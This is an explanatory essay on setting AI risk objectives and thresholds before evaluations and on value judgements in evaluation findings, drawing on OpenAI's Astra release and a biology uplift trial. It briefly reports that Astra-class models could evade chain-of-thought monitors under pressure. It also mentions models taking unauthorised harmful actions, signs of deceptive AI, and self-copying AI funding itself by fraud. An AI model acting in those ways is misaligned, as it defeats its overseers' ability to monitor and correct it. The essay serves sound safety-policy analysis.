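# Stating risk objectives before AI safety evaluations, and separating values from evidence

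## What a risk objective is and where it enters an AI evaluation

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Such a test is an *evaluation*, a structured way to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well people can stop it. An evaluation can show that a model writes working attacks on a web browser. Whether the company should sell access to that model also depends on what the company wants to protect and how much danger it will accept in exchange for the benefits.

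A *risk objective* is a statement of what a decision should protect or achieve, such as fewer deaths from misuse, made without reference to any particular model's results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives an example from safety engineering, that no single failure shall cause loss of life. People have long disagreed about whether to write such statements before the evidence comes in. A related dispute is whether the experts who gather the evidence can keep their own values out of it.

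OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a convenient example because the company had published its rule beforehand and gave its reasons at the time. The rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's *safety framework*, which is a published policy on how a developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, but that the company's safeguards were good enough to release it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

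### From objective to decision

Seven links connect an objective to a decision like this one. Companies divide the work differently, so the third column gives the usual actors.

| Link | What it is | Who acts | Values or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk objective | What the decision should protect or achieve | Company leadership and board; lawmakers | Values |
| Risk threshold | A limit on the probability and severity of harm | Leadership and board, or a regulator | Values, informed by facts about costs and benefits |
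| Risk model | The path from a model's abilities to harm | Safety staff and outside experts | Mostly evidence, with a choice of which paths to study |
| Capability threshold | A level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt | Safety staff and leadership; a law may demand that one exist | Both |
| Indicator | A measurable stand-in for risk, such as a test score | Evaluation team, outside evaluators | Mostly evidence |
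| Test result | What the model did | Evaluation team, outside evaluators | Evidence, with judgement in the scoring |
| Decision | Release, restrict, delay or halt | Leadership, under the board's oversight; a regulator with the power to intervene | Both |

OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or an economic loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. One can infer a risk objective from this definition, although the framework does not list objectives under that name. No experiment could have settled whether to write "thousands" or "hundreds", or whether to put deaths and dollars in one definition. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

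A risk threshold needs a probability as well as a severity, but the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, with no number for what is sufficient. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a full statement, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Setting X and Y requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choosing how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to do this.

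Developers measure the increase in risk against different baselines. OpenAI's framework tracks only harms that people could not already cause with existing tools, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline. Other developers compare a new model with their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that with a moving baseline, each release can appear to add little risk while the total risk grows.

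The next step is the risk model, which many companies call a threat model. OpenAI considered two paths to severe cyber harm from Astra. In one, a malicious user gets the model to attack well-defended systems. In the other, the model takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. Evidence bears on every step of the malicious-user path: how many people would try, how often they would get past the safeguards, how much the model would help them, and how much damage would follow. Choosing which paths to include takes some judgment, since nobody can map every route by which a general-purpose technology might cause harm. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, reviews and approves the risk models.

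A capability threshold should follow from the risk threshold and the risk model. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a board will accept at most an extra 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its AI model leads to a severe cyberattack. The risk model estimates that 50 hostile groups try to use the AI model each year and that one in ten gets past the safeguards, leaving five able to use it. To stay within the board's limit, the AI model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.001 ÷ 5 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The capability threshold is the skill level at which experts expect the AI model to raise a group's chance by more than that.

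If the board decides to accept a risk of 1 in 100, the permitted boost per group rises tenfold, to 1 in 500. The same increase follows if the board's tolerance stays where it was but new tests show that only one hostile group in a hundred gets past the safeguards. Both changes lead to the same capability threshold, though the first is a change of values and the second a change of evidence. An outsider who sees only the capability threshold cannot tell which change occurred. This seems to be the clearest reason for writing the risk threshold down separately.

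Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI developers asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm but paid little attention to how likely that harm was. A capability threshold set this way can be too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm even when a model has the ability.

Astra would reach the Critical capability threshold if it met either of two conditions. The first was the ability to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second was the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI published this wording in April 2025 and applied it almost unchanged in September 2026, so the threshold was in place before the findings.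 The evaluators still had to interpret "many" and "hardened".

Evaluators cannot test such a condition directly, so they need indicators. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes designing an evaluation as moving from a broad safety concern to an outcome and then to something measurable. If the concern is that a non-expert could make a bioweapon, one relevant outcome is that a model supplies technically sound protocols, and a score on a biology test is one way to measure it. Another outcome is that the model helps a bad actor plan. Evaluators can measure this with an *uplift* study, which compares how people perform a task with and without the model, here by the planning time saved. Neither the test score nor the time saved measures the risk itself, because a model may repeat a protocol that anyone could find online, and a good plan is not enough to carry out an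 attack.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen material from the test during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working through these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

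None of these results is equivalent to the Critical threshold, and the framework names no score that would count as reaching it. OpenAI reached its verdict by considering all the evidence together. Earlier, on 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting on that uncertainty treats a missed danger as worse than a needless delay. Philosophers call the underlying problem *inductive risk*, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, where each kind of error has its own consequences.

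Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The evidence they had was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also disclosed that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers pushed them to. The company judged the remaining risk "sufficiently" small and at first limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. Someone could accept all of these figures and still reject the conclusion, because the framework doesn't state a probability to check it against.

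OpenAI's procedure has been changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before public release.

Regulators have so far focused mainly on the middle of this chain, the capability thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their capability thresholds. In the passages that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces from both texts, the developer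 sets the level. Regulators could have a larger role. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify an authority that could veto the release.

### Thresholds on risk, capability and compute

Three kinds of threshold appear in debates about AI, and they differ in what they measure.

A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A *capability threshold*, such as OpenAI's Critical level, is based on what a model can do. A *compute threshold* is based on the amount of calculation used to train it. The EU AI Act, for instance, classes general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations,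 the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

Measures closer to actual harm are harder to obtain. A developer knows its training compute early and fairly exactly, but compute is a poor guide to who might get hurt. Risk estimates address that question, but they are still very unreliable for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They also recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit allow thresholds based on either capability or risk.

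The term "risk threshold" can mislead. OpenAI's 2023 framework used it for levels of capability, and Meta's framework uses it for levels of uplift. Here, it always means a limit on the probability and severity of harm.

### Order and separation

People who want values settled before the evidence arrives often treat two claims as one. The first, about *order*, is that decision-makers should state their objectives and the risk they will accept before they see the findings. The second, about *separation*, is that those who assess the evidence should make no value judgements and should leave these to the decision-makers. Separation has a long history in US regulation, where a 1983 report divided risk assessment (estimating how likely and severe harms are) from risk management (deciding what to do about them).

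ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, supports stating objectives first. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so nobody can say how large a risk is until somebody has stated the objectives. Under the standard, an organisation first specifies how much risk, and of what type, it may take, in keeping with its values. It then analyses the risks and compares the results with those criteria.

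ISO (2018) applies this order loosely, though. It calls the criteria "dynamic", expects organisations to amend them where necessary, and lists "reconsider objectives" among the things an organisation may do after the comparison. It also accepts that opinions, biases and judgements may influence the analysis. It asks organisations to document these influences and tell the decision-makers about them, but doesn't ask them to separate values from evidence. ISO's *Risk management* page lists a third edition at the committee draft stage.

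Ziosi and colleagues doubt that it is easy to set objectives before identifying risks with advanced AI, even if that order is relaxed. A company may not know enough about a new system to set sensible objectives at the outset, and what it learns while identifying risks can change what it thinks is worth protecting. This is a fair objection to fixing objectives permanently, but not to separating values from evidence.

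In an invented example, two companies each run the same uplift study, in which 40 novices try to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, half of them with the company's model and half without. Without the model, 5 of 20 succeed. With it, 6 of 20 clearly succeed, and 3 more submit plans with a gap that a capable person might be able to fill. The model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points if those 3 plans count as failures and by 20 if they count as successes.

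Months earlier, the first company's board wrote that it would not release a model that added more than 10 points. Its evaluators have to report whether the model exceeded that limit. They count the borderline plans as successes because they think a missed danger would be far worse than a delayed product. The company set its risk objective before the evaluation, but its evaluators let their own values affect the evidence they reported.

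At the second company, the evaluators report both figures and take no view on which to use. The board starts to discuss how much uplift it will accept only after reading them. The company has kept values separate from evidence, but it did not state its risk objective before the evaluation, so nothing prevents the board from settling on a limit that its new model happens to meet.

Different evidence bears on each claim. If decision-makers tend to adjust their standards once they know the results, that is a reason to state the risk objective before the evaluation. If evaluators cannot score a borderline plan without some view of which mistake is worse, it may be impossible to fully separate values from evidence, however early the board writes down its limit.

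## The argument for setting the acceptable level of risk in advance

A company that has paid to develop an AI model has strong reasons to release it. If nobody has written down how much risk would be too much, its leaders can find grounds for accepting whatever risk estimate the assessment produces. This is one of five arguments that Koessler and colleagues give for risk thresholds, and it depends the most on timing, because a limit set after seeing the estimate doesn't constrain the decision. They argue from incentives and cite no experiment on this point, though researchers have tested prior commitment in other settings.

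Some harms, such as cyberattacks, already happen, so someone has to estimate their current level before anyone can set a limit on the increase. The argument still holds because the limit is set before anyone estimates how much harm the new model adds.

The other four arguments concern the effects of having a limit. A risk threshold limits harm to society, most of which falls on people outside the company, so it can bring the company's conduct closer to what the public cares about. It can also be stated in one unit, such as expected deaths, for very different dangers. Without a common unit, a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from its model's persuasive abilities than from its ability to act on its own, although Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could fix this. A threshold also ties the estimate to a decision, which makes it harder to commission a risk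 assessment and then ignore it. Finally, a threshold lets the company choose its safeguards and look for better or cheaper ones, whereas a regulator that prescribed particular safeguards now might lock in immature ones. However, the regulator must then check the company's estimates, which takes a lot of effort and expertise.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, adds a practical reason. Safeguards against biological or advanced cyber threats can take a long time to prepare, so a developer needs to know early what would make them necessary.

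### A limit of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a developer's board has said in writing that it will not release a model that raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than 1 in 10,000. Its risk team then estimates that a new model would raise the chance by 3 in 10,000, even with the planned safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues call this residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation. A second developer has the same model and the same estimate but no written limit.

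| Move | No limit on record | Limit of 1 in 10,000 on record |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | Open, if the board calls 3 in 10,000 acceptable | Closed, unless the board breaks its own rule |
| Strengthen the safeguards | Open, with no target | Open, with a target of cutting the risk by two-thirds |
| Release to fewer users | Open, with no target | Open, if this brings the risk down to the limit |
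| Delay or cancel | Open | Open, and the default if nothing else works |
| Estimate the risk again | Open, with little to gain | Open, with a lot to gain from a lower figure |
| Raise the limit | Does not arise | Open, and visible to outsiders if the limit is public |

The second board can release the model without lying. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, an extra annual chance of 3 in 10,000 comes to three expected deaths a year, and someone will point out that the model could save more lives than that by speeding up medical research. That may be true, but the board could have said the same about 6 in 10,000, or 20, and outsiders can't tell where it would have stopped. The first board would have to explain why it now accepts three times the risk it said it would.

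Restricting access lowers the risk, but it is hard to say by how much. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat it as a multiplier on expected harm. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public interface, less than 1 for more tightly controlled access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download. The first developer would need a form of access with a multiplier of a third or less. With a multiplier of 0.3, the result would be 0.9 in 10,000 and the developer could release the model. With 0.5, it would be 1.5 in 10,000 and the developer could not. Anterola and colleagues chose their multipliers by judgement, for illustration, and say their evidence is weakest on this point.

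The board also has to specify what its limit covers. US rocket launches used to have separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them, which hardly changed the total. If the board doesn't specify this, the developer's staff could divide the 3 in 10,000 risk among three routes to an attack, at 1 in 10,000 each, and report that every route is within the limit.

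### Pressure on the estimate

The estimate so far is a single number, but a risk team would normally report a range. Suppose the team thinks 10 groups attempt such an attack each year, one in ten gets past the model's safeguards, and the model then raises a group's chance of success by 3 in 10,000. This gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.0003 = 0.0003, the original estimate.

All of these inputs are uncertain. An analyst who assumes 5 groups, with one in twenty getting past the safeguards, gets 0.75 in 10,000, which is under the limit. If the boost per group is also slightly smaller, at 2 in 10,000, the result falls to 0.5 in 10,000. Another analyst who keeps the original figures for groups and safeguards but puts the boost at 5 in 10,000 gets a result of 5 in 10,000.

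A tenfold range like this is plausible. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, even though cybercrime happens every day. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to support any numerical limit.

A limit gives people a reason to choose the lower inputs, because halving two uncertain inputs then decides whether the company can sell its product. Without a limit, nobody gains much by doing so, because the board can accept the higher estimate anyway. Koessler and colleagues list this among their four objections to risk thresholds, since a threshold increases the temptation to adjust the estimate even though it removes the temptation to adjust the standard.

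There is some testimony that this happens. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes working under an Anthropic policy that could have forced the company to pause if its models reached certain levels of ability. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that they had not, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes the same incentive. Karnofsky had reason to stress the policy's faults, since he works at Anthropic, is married to its president, and was defending a decision to loosen the policy. His account also concerns capability thresholds rather than a numerical limit on risk. Still, he describes the same mechanism as in the example, and he was in a position to see it.

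Koessler and colleagues suggest several remedies. Regulators could check the company's estimates or produce their own. Companies could bring in more assessors, including outsiders, and give each only one part of the problem. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much the model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. An assessor who sees one step cannot easily tell which answer would bring the total risk estimate under the limit. But if the company picks the assessors and combines their answers, it keeps some control over the result.

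Outside review of the tests themselves would help too. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, observes that companies often rely on the claim that their models cannot yet do something dangerous. To support this claim, evaluators have to give a model harder and harder tasks until it fails. Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that designs such tests, worries that companies publish looser, exploratory results as though they showed the limit of the model's abilities, and that few qualified outsiders read the results closely enough to object.

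Even if the range is reported honestly, the board must choose which figure in it to compare with its limit. If it uses the best guess of 3 in 10,000, it must cut the risk by two-thirds. If it uses the top of the range, it must cut the risk by four-fifths, and if it uses the bottom, it can release the model today. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with how severe and irreversible the harm is. The size of that margin depends on how many needless delays the board would accept to avoid missing a danger. That is a value judgement, so a board that wants to guard against hindsight should settle it along with the limit.

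Even if a prior limit just moves the pressure from the limit to the estimate, it may still help, because outsiders can check parts of an estimate. They can hire people to attack the safeguards and count how many succeed, whereas no test could show that a risk of 3 in 10,000 is too high. But a biased estimate misleads everyone who relies on it, including regulators, and the developer with no limit has little reason to hide the 3 in 10,000. Karnofsky similarly argues that it is easier to be honest in a risk report when a bad result does not bring drastic consequences. The case for a prior limit therefore seems strongest where outsiders can check the estimate, and much weaker for biological attacks if the evidence is as thin as Anterola and colleagues found.

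Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable estimates as the main objection to risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. They conclude that thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. In the example, staff might have to notify the board or run further tests with outside evaluators because of the 3 in 10,000 figure. A company might also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the risk estimates, because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates.

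This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it weakens the argument about hindsight. A developer can nearly always find a reason to distrust a risk estimate for AI. If distrust is enough to set the limit aside, a board that wants to release its model can still find an excuse to do so, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

### The case for flexibility

One of the two remaining objections is that AI models, like electricity, have countless uses, and a developer can neither foresee nor answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict the limit to certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm where no other company stands between the developer and the victims. The other objection is that setting a limit means deciding how much a human life is worth and how much to care about future generations, and people will disagree about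 both. The reply is that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

Neither reply addresses the possibility that the people who set the limit will later have good reason to think they got it wrong. They may have misunderstood how the harm would happen. Painter recalls that some early company policies mentioned AI systems that copy themselves across the internet and fund themselves through fraud. He now worries more about AI systems that automate AI research, because it would be hard to put an upper bound on their other abilities. A company that had based its limits on the earlier scenario would have been watching for the wrong threat.

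Karnofsky now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had expected. When staff find a rule unreasonable, they tend to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. Even a reasonable rule can draw effort away from more useful work. He worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, took effort away from more ordinary security work.

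People may also learn what they value only when they see the options. Suppose the first developer's staff propose to release the model only to laboratories that work on vaccines. They estimate that this would still add 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, because some people outside those laboratories would gain access, but that it could greatly reduce the number of people an attack would kill. The board set its limit on the chance of an attack, but its members may realise when they see this option that they care more about the number of deaths.

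Koessler and colleagues think benefits should count when someone sets a risk threshold. They interpret the common advice to ignore benefits once the risk exceeds the limit as applying only when someone later uses the threshold. Counting benefits in advance works if people can predict them. Maritime regulators have tried to work out how much benefit justifies a given risk of death, measuring benefit by company revenue, but revenue is a poor measure for an AI model whose greatest contribution might be to basic science.

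When a board loosens its limit shortly after an unwelcome result, it is hard to tell whether it has learned something or is making excuses. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the LessWrong forum, lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, including signs of deceptive behaviour by AI. The post claims that models have since met or nearly met all of them, and concludes that companies should pause. A sceptic could answer that the 2020 conditions would have been too crude, and that people were right to change their minds. Because the conditions are hypothetical, there is no record of the reasons behind them to help settle the disagreement. They were also chosen with hindsight.

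### Rules for revising a limit

One reply to the case for flexibility is that a board may change its limit if it does so publicly, gives reasons, and has no model over the current limit awaiting release. Next year, the first developer's board could restate its limit in terms of deaths and explain what it learned from the vaccine proposal, but it could not make that change in the week it received the estimate of 3 in 10,000.

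Karnofsky similarly distinguishes what he calls a principled revision, which he prefers, from changing a policy at the "last possible moment". He thinks a last-minute change would signal to other developers that they can drop commitments as soon as these become inconvenient. A company can also schedule its reviews in advance. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to re-examining its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

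It is unclear, though, when a revision counts as separate from a release. A large developer usually has one model in training while it tests another, so a release is usually pending. Staff may also have a good idea of what the next model will be able to do. Karnofsky writes that when Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, its leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would reach the thresholds with more burdensome requirements within two years. Whether two years seems far enough away or like a last chance to change the rules depends on how much one trusts the company.

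The reply also does not settle who judges the reasons. On LessWrong, where *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also appeared, one commenter objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answers that the revision took about a year of hard work, so in practice Anthropic could not change the policy at any time. That may be true, but outsiders cannot see how difficult it is to change the policy, and the difficulty may disappear when a company's leaders are in a hurry.

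Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser policy is worse. But outsiders often can't do that reliably, so a presumption against loosening makes sense. If they could, they could also judge a release on its merits, and there would be much less need to set a limit in advance.

A regulator, rather than the company, could set the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have better incentives, since most of the people at risk are outside the company. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that companies could exceed but not undercut, although enforcing it would require an oversight body with the power to audit them. A regulator might still keep a mistaken limit for too long.

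### If-then commitments

A risk threshold sets a limit on acceptable danger but doesn't specify how the company will respond to that danger. An *if-then commitment* also specifies the response. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines it as a promise that if a model has a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the company will delay development or release if they are not ready.

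His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines this person as having a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the company may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. If the company cannot do this, it should not release the model or even keep it.

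Because tests can miss abilities, Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the dangerous ability. He also sees the format as a way for people with different expectations about AI to agree. Those who expect the ability to arrive soon get protection, and if it never arrives, as others expect, the format requires little beyond the cost of testing.

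Painter says company leaders tend to see the teams that build new models as central to the business and security as a nice extra. Once a company has promised not to go further without better security, the security team could hold up the next model, so leaders hire security staff earlier. He says he has seen this happen, though he also advises companies on writing these policies.

The example does not set an acceptable level of risk. Suppose ten such people try each year, that none could succeed without the model, and that each has a 10% chance of success once past the safeguards. If the safeguards fail one time in a hundred, the yearly chance of an attack rises by about 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. To stay within the board's limit of 1 in 10,000, the safeguards could fail only one time in 10,000. Either rate might count as "reliably" stopping people, so an if-then commitment still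 needs a risk threshold to determine how good the safeguards have to be.

Fixing the response also gives up the freedom that Koessler and colleagues valued, since the company has to name its safeguards before anyone knows which will work. The more burdensome the response, the more a company gains by finding that the condition for triggering it has not been met. The pressure Karnofsky later described at Anthropic came from safeguards he did not think the company could build in time without pausing. He now favours goals that are ambitious but achievable. These would put less pressure on the evaluators, but an achievable goal may still leave more risk than the company's board, or anyone else, would have accepted beforehand.

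Many proposals also include an escape clause, which lets a company continue if less careful competitors are about to overtake it. In the version Painter helped develop, a company that uses the clause must tell the authorities that the overall risk is now intolerable, push for government action, and be open with its staff and the public. Williams and Freund warn that a company relying on such a clause would have a reason to argue that its own model adds little to the risk, even when it adds a lot.

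## Why evaluation findings contain value judgements

Even an evaluator with nothing to gain from a model's release has to decide when the evidence of a danger is strong enough to report. Waiting for more evidence risks missing a real danger, while reporting early risks raising a false alarm. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave this choice to someone else. If scientists can't, a board that states its objectives before an evaluation will still have to rely on findings that contain the evaluators' value judgements.

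### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version of what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. It runs as follows:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
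4. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

In Rudner's examples, people want very strong evidence before they accept that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill. They will accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

Statisticians face the same choice when they pick a significance level. A researcher who uses the common 5% level accepts that, when there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will seem to show one. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and no calculation can determine which error is worse.

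Rudner argued that even a perfectly unbiased scientist has to make value judgements as part of the science. Others had already pointed out that scientists choose their topics and bring their biases to work. Rudner thought this was a weak argument, since one can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science and that bias is a fault to correct.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise, proposing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose tests on a sample make it 99% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. Someone who knows only the hypothesis can't say how bad a mistake would be, because she doesn't know who will get the vaccine, but she can still report the 99% probability.

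An AI evaluation has several users. A developer might use a finding about a model's hacking ability to decide on a release, while a hospital might use it to decide how urgently to update its software. The two face different consequences if the finding is wrong, so a single verdict of "dangerous" or "safe" is unlikely to suit both.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is strong enough. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, finds this unpersuasive because the probability itself can account for doubts about its value. An analyst who thinks 10% and 20% are equally plausible can report 15% and add that she expects new data to change the figure.

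This works in principle, but the analyst still has to choose the 10% and the 20%. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, points out that Jeffrey saw "great practical difficulties" in choosing a probability without using values, since there is no agreed procedure for turning evidence into one. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, in part by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. An adviser can hold a vague belief in private, but a figure in her report will affect what other people do.

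### From a probability to a decision

If evaluators follow Jeffrey and report a probability, the decision-maker needs a way to use it. Jeffrey's general rule is to pick whichever of two actions has the better expected result, and a simple version of this rule fits safety decisions.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. The decision-maker can act, for example by adding safeguards, or carry on as planned. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, where she acts and the model turns out to be safe. Let *M* be the loss from a miss, where she carries on and the model turns out to be dangerous. *M* is the harm that acting would have prevented, minus the loss that acting itself would have caused.

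The expected cost of acting is then (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of carrying on is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a decision-maker should act when the probability of danger is above 1/2. If a miss is nine times as bad, she should act above 1/10, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1/100. A company that restricts a model because it "cannot rule out" a danger is in effect using a low threshold. The rule depends only on how much worse one error is than the other, so a board can use it without putting a price on a human life. But the board must say how many needless delays it would accept to avoid one missed danger.

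The ratio also depends on what "acting" means. MacGillivray gives the example of flood risk, which a government can reduce by moving people away, building levees or planning evacuations. Overestimating the risk does much more harm if it leads to resettling a town than if it leads to a better evacuation plan. With an AI model, a false alarm does far less harm if it leads to closer screening of biology questions than if it cancels the release. A 13% chance of danger could therefore justify the screening but not the cancellation. An evaluator who reports only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" has to guess which response the board is considering.

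Jeffrey noted that many statisticians of his time thought nobody could justify a numerical probability in many cases. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed that an investigator choose, before inspecting a sample, a rule that states which hypothesis to accept for each possible result. The investigator picks the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey considered this extremely pessimistic. Wald's method, like the cost-ratio rule, requires someone to say how bad each error would be, but the investigator must do so before seeing the data.

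### One biology trial, two decisions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that shows how much can depend on the cost ratio. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which normally block some dangerous requests.

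The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, and one could read the result as evidence that the models gave no dangerous help.

But the trial had little chance of detecting such help, because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Given how rarely people in the internet group succeeded, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who takes "no significant difference" to mean "safe" is therefore accepting a high risk of missing a real effect, perhaps without realising it.

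Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI access makes people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all.

Suppose a developer would add safeguards if its models more than doubled a novice's chance of success at such a task. Hong and colleagues don't report the probability that uplift exceeds this threshold, but one can approximate it by assuming that the logarithm of the uplift follows a bell curve. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are about −0.30 and 0.96, so the curve has its centre at 0.33 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the centre, and about 13% of the curve lies beyond that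 point. As a check, the same curve gives an 85% chance of any uplift, very close to the published figure.

A reader who thinks a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm should act, because 13% is above her threshold of 10%. One who thinks they are equally costly should not, because his threshold is 50%. They can agree on every fact about the trial. The costs here are illustrative, and so is the cut-off of 2, which matters just as much:

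| Uplift that counts as dangerous | Approximate probability | Act if a miss costs more than this many times a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any (more than 1) | 85% | 0.2 |
| More than 1.5 | 41% | 1.4 |
| More than 2 | 13% | 6.6 |
| More than 2.5 | 3.5% | 28 |

If the cut-off were 2.5, even the more cautious reader would continue. The cut-off should come from the developer's risk threshold and risk model, which are not for the people who run the trial to decide.

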